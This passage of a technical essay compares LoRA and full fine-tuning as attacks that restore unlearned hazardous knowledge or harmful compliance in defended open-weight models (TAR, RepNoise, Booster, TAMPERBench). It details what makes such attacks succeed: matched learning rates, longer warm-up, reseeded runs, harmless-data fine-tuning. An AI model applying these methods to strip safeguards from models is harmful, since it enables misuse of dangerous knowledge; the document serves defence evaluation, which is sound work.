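Tamirisa and colleagues reply that future work "could easily address these limitations" by adding the missing attacks to training. Earlier versions of TAR had failed against an attack that trains on the retain set and the forget set in turn. To support their reply, they compared a model trained without this type of attack with one trained with it.

| Test attacks | Not in training | In training |
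|---|---|---|
| The added attack type | 58.7% | 29.7% |
| All 26 attacks | 44.9% | 35.2% |

The figures are forget accuracies on the biology questions after attack. The patch nearly eliminated the recovery from the attack it targeted, even though the test version of that attack ran for 500 steps rather than 64 and took the two data sets in the opposite order. It also helped against the other attacks. Two of the 26 test attacks were of the added type, so the average for the other 24 must have fallen from about 43.8% to 35.7%. This gives some support to the idea that simulating one more attack also helps the model resist others.

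However, the added attack was also full fine-tuning, at the same learning rates as the others, and differed only in its data. The experiment shows that TAR can learn to resist a new sequence of data within an attack family, but it doesn't directly test whether TAR can learn to resist another family. The study doesn't include a version of TAR trained against LoRA.

Such a version seems feasible, since the method can train against any attack that a developer can simulate, and LoRA needs less memory than the attacks TAR already uses. It would probably improve resistance to the LoRA settings used in training. It is less clear whether it would improve resistance to other settings, because an attacker can also choose the rank, the scale α and which matrices to adapt. One of Yin and colleagues' calibrated models resisted LoRA at rank 8 but not at rank 32. TAR might behave differently, but a version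 trained against one rank would still need to be tested at others.

Patching also takes compute. If each of the 750 repetitions simulates one 64-step attack, training takes 48,000 attack steps, and a 500-step attack uses about 1% as many. Extra resistance can also make the model less useful. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised λ_TR from 1 to 4, post-attack forget accuracy fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, but retain accuracy before the attack fell from 62.5% to 54.7%. They don't report how adding the attack type affected retain accuracy.

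Timing is the most serious limit on patching because, as they acknowledge, nobody can withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. A developer can patch a gap found before release, but anyone who already has the weights can keep using the unpatched version. The possibility of a patch is therefore a good reason to test with LoRA before release, though it does little to help a developer who has released a model after testing only with full fine-tuning.

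### A comparison on TOFU

TAR is a single defence, and its weakness could come from its training against simulated attacks. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* compares full fine-tuning and LoRA attacks on models without such training. Its main experiments used LoRA for both the unlearning and the attack. An appendix reports the same experiments on models unlearned with full fine-tuning, which were attacked once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA.

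The researchers, from Yonsei University in Seoul, started with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model trained on TOFU's fictitious authors. They made it forget ten of these authors with three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB trains the model's outputs to match those of its original version on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set.

They then fine-tuned each model for up to 47 steps on one of two relearn sets and asked it for the full names of the forgotten authors. An answer counted only if it contained the exact name. One relearn set contained other questions about the forgotten authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors in the same format as the test questions. A control model trained without the forgotten authors never produced any of the names after the same fine-tuning.

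LoRA achieved "faster and more effective recovery" than full fine-tuning on the fully unlearned models. The researchers call this surprising, given how few parameters LoRA trains. They plot the success rates step by step but don't summarise the size of the gap. They attribute the result to LoRA restricting the update to a small set of low-rank parameters, which they say lets the model recover the content with little fine-tuning.

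This explanation is incomplete. As in the toy problem, a restriction helps only if it excludes the directions that slow the search down, and the researchers don't test whether LoRA's restriction does this. One test would be to vary the rank. If the restriction itself helps the attacker, lower ranks should do better once each attack has a suitable learning rate. The calibration experiments showed no such pattern, although their attacks may not have had suitable learning rates either.

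The learning rates are the weakest part of the comparison. Full fine-tuning used 2 × 10⁻⁶ and LoRA used 1 × 10⁻⁴, which is 50 times higher. The description of the experiments doesn't mention a search over learning rates for either attack. The LoRA rate is the one the researchers used for LoRA unlearning, and the full fine-tuning rate is the one they used for full unlearning with gradient ascent. For NPO and SCRUB, they unlearned at 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the full fine-tuning attack used less than half the learning rate of the unlearning it was meant to reverse.

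With Adam, each step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so 47 steps of full fine-tuning could move each weight by roughly 0.0001 at most. A full attack would look weak after so little movement, even if it would have recovered everything with more steps or a higher learning rate. The result does show that LoRA can recover more than full fine-tuning when both use ordinary settings, but full fine-tuning might do at least as well as LoRA with better settings.

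### Learning rates and step sizes

Using the same learning rate for both attacks, as in the TAR experiments, doesn't make them equal either. The learning rate η determines how far the weights move in full fine-tuning, but in LoRA it determines how far A and B move, and the weights change only through their product.

The first step of an attack shows the difference. B starts at zero, so A has no gradient yet and stays where it is, while Adam moves each entry of B by about η. Each entry of the weight matrix then changes by α/r times a sum of r products, each of size η × a, where a is the typical size of an entry of A. If their signs are random, the sum grows with the square root of r, and the change is about

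(α/r) × √r × a × η = (α/√r) × a × η.

One common way to initialise A is to draw its entries uniformly between −1/√k and 1/√k. For a matrix with k = 4,096, this gives a ≈ 0.009. The LoRA attacks on TAR used α = 32 and r = 16, so their first step changed a typical weight by 8 × 0.009 × η = 0.072η. For the TOFU attacks, the calculation uses α = 32 and r = 8, on the assumption that the attacks had the same settings as the researchers' LoRA unlearning.

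| Comparison | Full learning rate | LoRA learning rate | First LoRA step relative to first full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, lower of two rates | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0.07 |
| TOFU | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | about 5 |

These are rough figures for a typical weight. They cover only the first step, after which A starts to move as well, and they don't account for the fact that a low-rank change can affect the model's output more than a scattered change of the same size. Still, by these estimates LoRA had the advantage with much smaller initial steps in one case and larger ones in the other, so larger steps can't be the whole reason for its success.

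Step size could still explain each result separately. On TOFU, full fine-tuning may have been too slow. Against TAR, small steps may have been an advantage, since Qi and colleagues suspect that the defence depends on instability at the start of fine-tuning. TAR's own tests hint at this. They included only one learning rate that was not used in training, 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is a tenth of the lower training rate. Full fine-tuning at this rate begins with steps about as small as those of the LoRA attacks, and unfamiliar learning rates are the other weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge. If small steps got both kinds of attack past TAR, a wider search within full fine-tuning could have exposed the same gap without LoRA.

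## Third view: the difference comes from the attack settings

On the third view, a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning may only mean that one attack had better settings. For either kind of relearning attack, the attacker chooses a learning rate, a learning rate schedule, a number of steps, a batch size and a training program, and the data order is usually random. If the settings explain the gap, it should shrink when each attack uses the best settings that a fair search can find.

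This view is consistent with the containment argument, which implies that the best full fine-tuning attack is at least as strong as the best LoRA attack. On this view, experiments sometimes show the opposite because testers rarely run the best full fine-tuning attack. The second view treats LoRA as a separate threat, so developers would need to add LoRA attacks to their tests. If the difference comes from the settings instead, they would need to try more settings for each type of attack, and a thorough search with full fine-tuning might expose most of what LoRA would.

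### Matching the learning rates

The TAR experiments used the same learning rate for both attacks. By the estimate in the previous section, LoRA's first step was only about 7% as large as full fine-tuning's, and the LoRA attacker would have needed a learning rate about 14 times higher to match it.

The required ratio depends on the LoRA settings. Setting the estimated first LoRA step, (α/√r) × a × η_LoRA, equal to the first full step, η_full, gives

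η_LoRA / η_full = √r / (α × a).

If α is twice the rank, a common choice, the ratio becomes 1/(2a√r). For a matrix with 4,096 columns, a ≈ 0.009, so the ratio is about 20 at rank 8 and 7 at rank 64.

After the first step A starts to move as well, so this is only a starting point, and the best rates have to be found by experiment. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, reports such experiments for ordinary fine-tuning. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. With each method at its best rate, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized data sets, as long as it adapted all the layers, including the feed-forward ones. It fell behind when it adapted only the attention layers, or when the data set was too large for the capacity of the added matrices. Relearning attacks typically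 use between ten and a few thousand examples, so they should mostly fall in the range where the two methods learn about equally well.

By the tenfold rule, LoRA's learning rate was too low in one of the previous section's comparisons and too high in the other. Against TAR, LoRA used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, a tenth of the matching rate. On TOFU, it used 50 times the full fine-tuning rate, five times the matching rate. LoRA recovered more in both cases, so a relatively higher learning rate can't explain both results.

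The rule also comes from models without defences. A defence such as TAR may make large steps destructive, so the best learning rate for both attacks could be much lower than usual. A tester therefore has to search for the best rate on the defended model.

### Running the same attack again

Qi and colleagues tested how much an attack's outcome varies when the attack family stays the same. They ran three full fine-tuning attacks from the original TAR study five times each on TAR's public biology model, using the original code and changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the data.

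The original study reported that two of these attacks recovered nothing and that the third reached about 45%. In the reruns, each attack's best run exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model's score of 71%. The originally reported scores fell within the range of the reruns, so the first measurements were valid, but each was a single draw from a wide distribution.

The original runs missed this variation because of a fault in the data-loading code. Tamirisa and colleagues had turned on random shuffling, but Qi and colleagues found that the software library preparing the data for training could replace the random order with a fixed one or override the tester's chosen seed. Qi and colleagues restored the randomness by shuffling the data before it reached that library.

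The TAR study first claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the revised version claims only 500. The reruns lasted 1,000 steps, so they count against the original claim but don't contradict the revised one. Such corrections seem to be common. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences have withstood only several hundred in tests by other researchers.

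With random variation this large, running each attack once gives weak evidence about which family of attacks is stronger. Suppose LoRA and full fine-tuning each break a defence in half of all runs. A tester who runs each attack once will see LoRA succeed and full fine-tuning fail a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), even though the two attacks are equally strong.

Testing an attack only once also misses the advantage an attacker gains by repeating it. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, one run will fail 70% of the time, but five runs will all fail only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep the best of many runs, so security depends on the best run.

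Chance is a less convincing explanation for LoRA's success against TAR, because Qi and colleagues reproduced that success with two different training programs. But chance could well explain why full fine-tuning had looked so weak.

They found the same problem with RepNoise (representation noising), a defence meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests even after fine-tuning. It pushes the model's activations on harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its developers describe it as removing harmful information, and they reported that a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with this defence still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

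The RepNoise code didn't shuffle the data and always chose the most probable next token when testing the model, so repeating an attack gave identical results. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and ran the attack five times at each of the three original learning rates. At the two higher rates, 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended model.

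### Changing the program and the schedule

Two programs can run an attack with the same nominal settings and still train the model differently. The original attack on RepNoise trained the model to predict every token in each example, including the question and the padding (filler tokens that make all examples in a batch equally long). Qi and colleagues wrote a second version with a widely used training library and trained only on the answers. With the same model, data and learning rates, their attack was more consistent and made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one.

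In this test, 75.3% of the test examples also appeared in the attack data, so the model may have learned some of the answers during the attack. Qi and colleagues kept the original split to avoid changing anything else. They avoided this problem in a further experiment by fine-tuning the RepNoise model on only 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The harmless examples couldn't have taught it that ability, so RepNoise must have left it in the weights.

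The more standard program also made attacks on TAR more stable and generally more successful. Changing the learning-rate schedule was even more informative. One of the original full fine-tuning attacks raised the learning rate gradually from near zero to its full value over 30 steps (a warm-up), then kept it constant. Its results varied widely, and it sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and gradually lowered the rate afterward. The new attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time, with almost the same amount of computation.

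Qi and colleagues traced the difference to the start of training. On the TAR model, the first few steps of the original attacks produced extremely large gradients and a spike in the loss. They suspect that these steps damaged the model by changing its weights too much. With the longer warm-up, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

Adding up the learning rates across steps gives a sense of how much gentler the new schedule is, because with Adam the sum roughly limits how far each weight can move. The table assumes a full learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a linear warm-up.

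| Schedule | Learning rate at step 1 | Sum over the first 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30-step warm-up | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100-step warm-up | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

The longer warm-up limits early movement to less than a third of what the original warm-up allowed. The experiment also changed the later part of the schedule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up, but the loss curves suggest that the early steps mattered most.

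A gentle start could also explain LoRA's success. Full fine-tuning with a 100-step warm-up takes seven steps to reach the size of LoRA's first step, so LoRA starts about as gently without a warm-up as full fine-tuning does with a long one.

One could test this by running the LoRA attack without warm-up and at a learning rate about 14 times higher, so that its first step matches that of full fine-tuning. If the LoRA attack then failed as often as full fine-tuning, step size would be the better explanation. If it still succeeded reliably, the low-rank restriction itself would probably matter.

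In the schedule experiment, TAR resisted neither full fine-tuning nor LoRA in attacks of 1,000 steps, so it isn't evidence that a defence can resist full fine-tuning but fail against LoRA. The test that suggested otherwise used too few full fine-tuning attacks.

LoRA broke TAR with a plain constant learning rate, whereas full fine-tuning needed either luck or a better schedule, as a defender of the second view could point out. This makes LoRA more convenient, and an attacker who tries only one configuration might well do better with it. But warm-up is a standard option in common training programs, and an attacker who sees the loss explode has an obvious reason to try it.

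The full fine-tuning attacks didn't need forget-set text. When Qi and colleagues applied the new schedule to the biology part of TAR's retain set, accuracy on the hazardous questions also largely recovered, though this run took nearly three times as much computation. This supports their view that TAR hides knowledge rather than removing it.

The format of the test questions can affect a model's score as much as the training does. Without fine-tuning, an earlier version of TAR's public biology model scored 24.0% in the standard format. Adding only the special marker that normally opens a text raised this to 39.8%, and putting the questions in the chat format and reading the model's whole answers gave more than 45%. The later version, which most of the experiments above used, stayed between 24% and 29% across the four combinations of marker and chat format. A tester who measured a LoRA attack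 in one format and a full attack in another could therefore find a large gap that the attacks did not cause.

### An equal search for both attacks

Qi and colleagues show that settings can decide whether an attack succeeds, but they don't search for the best settings in each attack family. TamperBench, a benchmark from Hossain and colleagues, comes closer to such a search. It covers nine attacks and 21 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

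Two of the nine attacks allow a direct comparison. Both train on the same kind of harmful data, 1,350 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, but one uses full fine-tuning and the other LoRA on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. The search of 40 configurations for each model and attack uses the results so far to choose the next one. It covers the following settings:

- learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³
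- six training lengths from 16 to 1,024 steps
- a constant or gradually falling learning rate
- three formats for the questions and answers
- for LoRA only, ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64, with α set to twice the rank.

The range of learning rates is wide enough for a fair comparison, because for any full fine-tuning rate up to 5 × 10⁻⁵, it also contains a LoRA rate 20 times higher, the largest ratio in the estimate above. However, the search covers a smaller share of LoRA's possible settings. Each method gets 40 trials, but excluding the learning rate, full fine-tuning has 36 possible combinations of settings and LoRA has 144.

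The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how harmful the model's answers are, taking into account whether it refuses and how specific and convincing it is when it complies. Among attacks that reduce MMLU-Pro performance by no more than 10%, each model's highest score averages 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA across the 21 models.

The best evidence so far for the third view is that LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks are practically equal on average when they use the same data and number of trials. Other choices had larger effects. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the LoRA attacker's data from 64 harmful examples to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. Allowing two other optimisers did not improve the score.

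The cap on lost ability matters for this comparison because full fine-tuning can badly damage a model's abilities. Without the cap, the most harmful full fine-tuning run on the defended model ReFAT reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 40% to zero. The most harmful run on the undefended Qwen3-8B lowered its score by about 41 percentage points. Such models comply with harmful requests but are probably too damaged to help much. A benchmark that ignored this damage would overstate the strength of full fine-tuning.

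The cap is only a rough filter because the test has 140 questions. At that size, a score of 44% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so some damaged models will pass by chance and some sound ones will be excluded. The cap is also less informative for a model that was already damaged before the attack. The TAR model in the benchmark, for example, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options gives about 10%.

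The most harmful attacks in the benchmark are usually jailbreak-tuning attacks, which train the model to comply when a request is framed in a particular way. All three jailbreak-tuning attacks use LoRA, but the benchmark doesn't also run them with full fine-tuning, so their success may come entirely from the data rather than from LoRA.

### Gaps that an average can hide

Near-equal averages don't show that the two attacks are equal on every model. Suppose LoRA scored 0.2 higher than full fine-tuning on ten models and 0.2 lower on the other eleven. The averages would differ by only about 0.01, but a gap of 0.2 in either direction could matter a lot to a developer releasing one of those models.

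In an earlier version of the benchmark, LoRA was at least as harmful as full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models, and it preserved their abilities about as well or better. Hossain and colleagues describe this as a slight advantage for LoRA. On the other seven models, LoRA was less harmful or preserved less ability. The stronger attack thus seems to vary from model to model, as one would expect if much of the difference came from settings and chance. A tester with time for only one type of attack would sometimes pick the weaker one.

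The average is also weak evidence about defended models, because 16 of the 21 models have no added defence. If the two attacks had tied on all 16, the difference of 0.01 would mean that full fine-tuning had an average advantage of about 0.04 on the five defended models. But a modest LoRA advantage on the undefended models could offset a larger full fine-tuning advantage on the defended ones, and the reverse is equally possible.

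Many of the models may be too easy to break. If both attacks push a model close to the highest score it can reach, the test can't show which is stronger. For instance, the strongest attack on the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 in the earlier version, and the Triplet defence lowered this by only 0.01. Comparing attack families is most informative on a defence that resists at least some attacks.

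TAR is such a case. A second automatic judge gave the TAR model an average score of 0.41 across the harmful attacks, against 0.76 for the undefended model. However, the listed search settings don't include warm-up, which was very important for TAR in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Low learning rates may partly make up for this, since they also keep the early steps small, but they slow down the whole attack. Some of TAR's apparent resistance could therefore come from the lack of warm-up, despite the 40 trials.

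TamperBench also searches for good defence settings for Booster and a TAR variant called TAR-V. Booster trains a model so that one step of harmful fine-tuning gains the attacker as little as possible. TAR-V simulates single-step attacks with plain gradient descent, whereas the original TAR simulates 64-step attacks with an Adam-type optimiser. For each defence, the search tries 30 configurations and looks for the one that leaves the model least harmful after a weakened attack. This attack uses the settings that worked best against the undefended model.

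Choosing a defence in this way tests it only against an attacker who doesn't adapt. A real attacker could run a new, full-strength search against the defended model, so the weakened attack gives an optimistic estimate of the defence's robustness.

A check on the benchmark's version of Booster used a weak LoRA attack, which scored only 0.18 on an undefended Llama 2 model. The same attack scored 0.03 on the version with Booster, a sixfold reduction. Such a check can confirm that the defence has some effect, but not that it would stop a well-tuned attack using either LoRA or full fine-tuning.

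### From refusal to unlearning

TamperBench measures refusal, so it provides only limited evidence about unlearning. A model that refuses a request may still contain the knowledge needed to answer it, so the attacker only has to remove the refusal. With an unlearned model, the attacker has to make the knowledge accessible again, which may be harder and may depend more on how the attack changes the weights. Full fine-tuning and LoRA could therefore be equally effective at removing refusals but differ at restoring knowledge.

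Qi and colleagues test unlearning, but they compare LoRA and full fine-tuning in only one configuration. A direct test of the third view would search attack settings equally thoroughly for both methods on unlearned models.

Without a fixed search budget, the third view would also be hard to refute. Whenever LoRA recovers more than full fine-tuning, someone can say that a longer search would have found a better full fine-tuning attack, since suitable weights must exist by the containment argument. Researchers can test the view only if they set the budget before they start, for example 40 trials each for LoRA and full fine-tuning, with the same data and a maximum number of steps. If LoRA still recovered clearly more across repeated searches, the difference would matter in practice, regardless of what an unlimited search might find.

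The calibrated SimNPO model would be a good candidate for such a test because it resisted full fine-tuning but not LoRA at rank 32. If the third view is right, a search over learning rates and schedules should raise full fine-tuning's score to about 0.27, the same as LoRA's.

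## Does a low-rank update change the model differently?

Even with equally good settings, LoRA and full fine-tuning would change the weights in different directions. The three views differ on whether this can only hinder an attacker, can help an attacker bypass a defence, or matters less than the attack settings.

### The first step

With plain gradient descent, each step of full fine-tuning changes a d × k weight matrix by −ηG, where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient, a d × k table of how fast the loss rises as each weight rises.

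LoRA trains A and B instead, so the attacked matrix is W₀ + sBA, where s = α/r.

1. The gradient for B is sGAᵀ, and the gradient for A is sBᵀG.
2. B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is zero and A doesn't move.
3. B moves from zero to −ηsGAᵀ.
4. The weight matrix therefore changes by sBA = −ηs²GAᵀA.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive both updates and point out that they differ even on identical training examples.

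The difference is the factor AᵀA. Each of the r rows of A is a direction in the layer's input space. Multiplying G by Aᵀ keeps only the part of the gradient along those directions, and multiplying by A turns the result back into a full-sized matrix. Any part of the gradient perpendicular to all r rows has no effect on the first step.

For example, take a matrix with one row of two weights, a gradient of (3, 1), and a rank-1 LoRA with A = (0.6, 0.8) and s = 1. Full fine-tuning lowers the first weight three times as much as the second. For LoRA, GAᵀ = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the update is proportional to (1.56, 2.08) and lowers the second weight more. A matrix with one row always has rank 1, so LoRA can eventually reach any pair of weights here, but it follows a different path to get there.

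At first, a random A of rank r captures on average only r/k of the gradient's squared size, where k is the number of inputs. That is 0.4% at rank 16 with 4,096 inputs. With α = 32 and the usual initialisation of A, the first LoRA step would lower the loss only about 0.5% as much as a full fine-tuning step at the same learning rate (s² × r/(3k)). An attacker can compensate with a higher learning rate, so the small first step isn't a handicap in itself.

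### How A changes later

After the first step, B is no longer zero and A starts to learn. For small steps, each update to the weight matrix is then roughly

−ηs²(GAᵀA + BBᵀG).

The second term includes parts of the gradient outside the span of A's rows, provided they affect outputs that B already affects. *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a LoRA step as the full gradient projected onto a low-rank subspace. This description is useful but not quite exact, because AᵀA also stretches some directions more than others and the subspace changes during training.

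It moves in a predictable way. If the gradient hardly changes between the first two steps, the second step turns A into

A(I + η²s²GᵀG),

where I is the identity matrix. An input direction in which the gradient is ten times stronger gets a boost a hundred times larger. LoRA thus starts with a random slice of the gradient and gradually turns towards its strongest directions.

This mechanism alone favours neither attack family, but it does predict that LoRA's results depend on the random start. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) starts the LoRA matrices from weights that matter for the unwanted information and reports faster, more stable unlearning. This is some evidence for the prediction, but it is indirect because it concerns removing information rather than recovering it. To test recovery, one could repeat a LoRA attack with several random versions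 of A, then with A frozen. If freezing A made little difference, its gradual turning couldn't explain LoRA's success. Work that Shuttleworth and colleagues cite found that training B alone performs almost as well as training both matrices, but on ordinary tasks rather than recovery.

### What Adam changes

Most relearning attacks use Adam or a similar optimizer, whose first step moves every trained parameter by about η, however small its gradient. In that step, full fine-tuning changes the matrix by −η sign(G), where sign(G) replaces each entry with +1 or −1. LoRA changes it by −ηs sign(GAᵀ)A. The scale s now appears once rather than twice because Adam cancels the factor s in B's gradient.

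Taking signs can also raise the rank of a full update, as in this example.

| Gradient | Signs |
|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | +1, −1, −1 |
| 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | +1, +1, −1 |
| 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | +1, +1, +1 |

Each row of the gradient adds 1 to every entry of the row above, so the gradient has rank 2, but the matrix of its signs has rank 3. In a real model, many weights barely affect the relearn set, but full fine-tuning with Adam moves them as far as the weights that matter. LoRA can't scatter its changes this way, because every row of its update is a combination of the same r rows of A.

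If scattered movement triggers a defence or damages the model, Adam gives LoRA an advantage over full fine-tuning. A tester could check this by running full fine-tuning with Adam but replacing each update with its best rank-16 approximation, rescaled to the original size. If the attack then succeeded against a defence that had stopped it before, the low-rank restriction would explain the change. If it still failed, something else, such as smaller steps, would have to explain LoRA's success.

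### When the rank limit holds LoRA back

Full fine-tuning should instead have the advantage when recovery needs a high-rank change. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces whose sizes are its singular values. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best rank-r approximation keeps only the r largest pieces.

Suppose the change needed to restore the knowledge has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1. Its squared size is 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 22. The best rank-1 update leaves (4 + 1 + 1)/22 = 27% of this undone, and the best rank-2 update leaves (1 + 1)/22 = 9%. If the four values were equal, these updates would leave 75% and 50% undone.

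| Rank of update | Undone, values 4, 2, 1, 1 | Undone, four equal values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 75% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

If the required weight change had 4,096 equal singular values, a rank-16 update would leave 99.6% of it undone. Whether LoRA can make most of the change therefore depends on how quickly the singular values fall, as well as on the rank.

We can't infer how much knowledge stays hidden from the share of unlearning's weight change that LoRA leaves in place. Reversing the largest piece of that change might restore every answer, or the answers might depend on a small piece that LoRA misses. An attacker also doesn't have to reverse the unlearning exactly, because any change that restores the answers is enough.

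A developer who still has the original model can test whether a low-rank update could reverse the unlearning without training anything. Subtracting the unlearned weights from the original ones gives the exact change that would reverse it. The developer can keep only the r largest singular components of that change, add them to the unlearned model and measure forget accuracy for different values of r. If accuracy returns at rank 8, the rank limit doesn't protect the model against LoRA at rank 8 or above on the same matrices. If it returns only at rank 1,000, that suggests full fine-tuning has an advantage, though some other low-rank change might still work.

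### Ranks measured in ordinary fine-tuning

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on up to 20 billion tokens of code and measured the rank of the weight changes. They defined rank as the number of singular values needed to account for 90% of a change's squared size. At the first checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the rank was already 10 to 100 times higher than the ranks people usually choose for LoRA, and it grew with more training. Changes had higher ranks in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers.

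The low-rank restriction also lowered programming performance in most comparisons. After training on 20 billion tokens, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4%. After training on a much smaller set of programming questions and answers, LoRA solved 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, against 49.7% for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method, so an unsuitable rate is less likely to explain the differences here than in the TOFU comparison of relearning attacks.

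These results don't show that good solutions need a high rank. Biderman and colleagues found that adding small random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar pattern of singular values, so much of the measured rank could come from scattered weight changes that do nothing useful. They say that low-rank solutions may exist even though full fine-tuning doesn't typically find them.

The amounts of data also differ greatly. A relearn set of 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each would contain half a million tokens, one five-hundredth of what the model had seen at the first checkpoint. At this scale, Schulman and colleagues' later finding that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning is probably the better guide.

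This suggests that full fine-tuning would have an advantage over LoRA on large relearn sets, but that neither would on small ones. An experiment could test this by attacking the same unlearned model with relearn sets ranging from ten examples to tens of thousands, with separate learning-rate searches for full fine-tuning and LoRA. If capacity is the limit, LoRA should fall behind as the set grows, and sooner at lower ranks.

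### Does unlearning hide knowledge behind a small change?

The early relearning attacks suggested that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights and only blocks access to it. If the block is a small, simple change, another such change should be enough to remove it, and LoRA should have the capacity to make it. Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning should then have an advantage once both have good settings.

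*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found supporting evidence in RMU-like methods, which work on a model's internal activations. Fine-tuning on a few samples from the forget set or related text fully restored the forgotten knowledge, while unrelated samples did not. WMDP biology samples also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology text can hardly teach a model about cybersecurity, so the two subjects probably shared a blocking mechanism that the fine-tuning removed.

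Xiao and colleagues provide a more detailed account of the block. In their experiments, relearning often reversed more than 90% of the unlearning in the directions where activations vary most. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a formula for the share of the change that an attack reverses in each direction:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T).

Here σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, an attack that has reversed 90% of the change in the first will have reversed only about 2% in the second. The formula comes from a linear approximation of training, so it is most reliable for short attacks.

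They also tested whether it matters which directions are excluded from the unlearning loss, or only how many. When they excluded the 32 strongest directions, the attack raised accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by 5.7 percentage points. When they excluded 32 random directions, it raised accuracy by 17.7 points. Two changes with the same number of directions can therefore differ a lot in how easily an attacker reverses them. This is a reason not to judge a LoRA attack by its rank alone. However, these are directions in the activations, and the results don't give the rank of the weight change.

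#### The rank of unlearning changes

Direct measurements of that rank are hard to find, and several methods assume that it is low. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, limits its unlearning update to rank r on the hypothesis that the necessary change is low-rank. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) gives a reason to expect a low rank for small forget sets. If each of n samples contributes one vector, the vectors span at most n directions. This limit applies to the data that the method works with, and the change in weights trained over many steps may have a higher rank.

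A low-rank change can be enough for unlearning. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a Llama 2 model on vague replacement answers. By their measures, the model forgot 81% of the targeted TOFU knowledge and kept 98% of the rest. Liu and colleagues also report that unlearning with LoRA alone works about as well as unlearning with full fine-tuning. As with margin calibration, subtracting the LoRA update completely reverses the unlearning, and that reversal has the same low rank.

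A new LoRA attack still has to learn the directions that the unlearning used, even when it trains the same matrices. The relearning test in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* applies rank-16 LoRA to the matrices that the unlearning changed, and the paper describes the attacker as working in the same parameter subspace. But LoRA's A matrix is initialised with random directions. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs, these capture only about 0.4% of any given direction that the unlearning used.

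One could test whether this matters by unlearning the same facts twice, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and then attacking each model with both methods. If the LoRA attack had an advantage only on the model unlearned with LoRA, the match in rank would be a plausible cause. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that LoRA recovered faster than full fine-tuning on models unlearned with full fine-tuning. A match in rank can't explain that result, but the two attacks used very different learning rates.

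#### The size of unlearning changes

A small change to the weights can have full rank, for example if unlearning shifts every weight by a tiny random amount.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, argue that unlearning with full fine-tuning produces this sort of small, diffuse change. Their argument relies on quantization, which saves memory by rounding weights to a few allowed values. With 4 bits, the gap between allowed values is an eighth of the largest weight in a block. If the largest weight is 0.08, the gap is 0.01, and a change of 0.0001 changes the rounded value of only about one weight in a hundred. Rounding would then erase most of the unlearning. They argue that LoRA tolerates higher learning rates and concentrates the change enough for it to survive rounding.

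Their experiments, on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to forget news articles or the Harry Potter novels, give this argument only partial support. They tested eight combinations of method and text, using full fine-tuning and a loss term for the retain set. If rounding erased the unlearning, the models' scores on questions about the forget set should have risen. The scores fell in seven cases and rose by one point in the eighth. Rounding also damaged the original model, which could mask some recovery, but the main effect was a loss of general ability. LoRA reduced that loss. With NPO on the novels, rounding lowered retained ability from 60.1 to 50.2 after full fine-tuning, but from 59.7 to 58.1 after LoRA.

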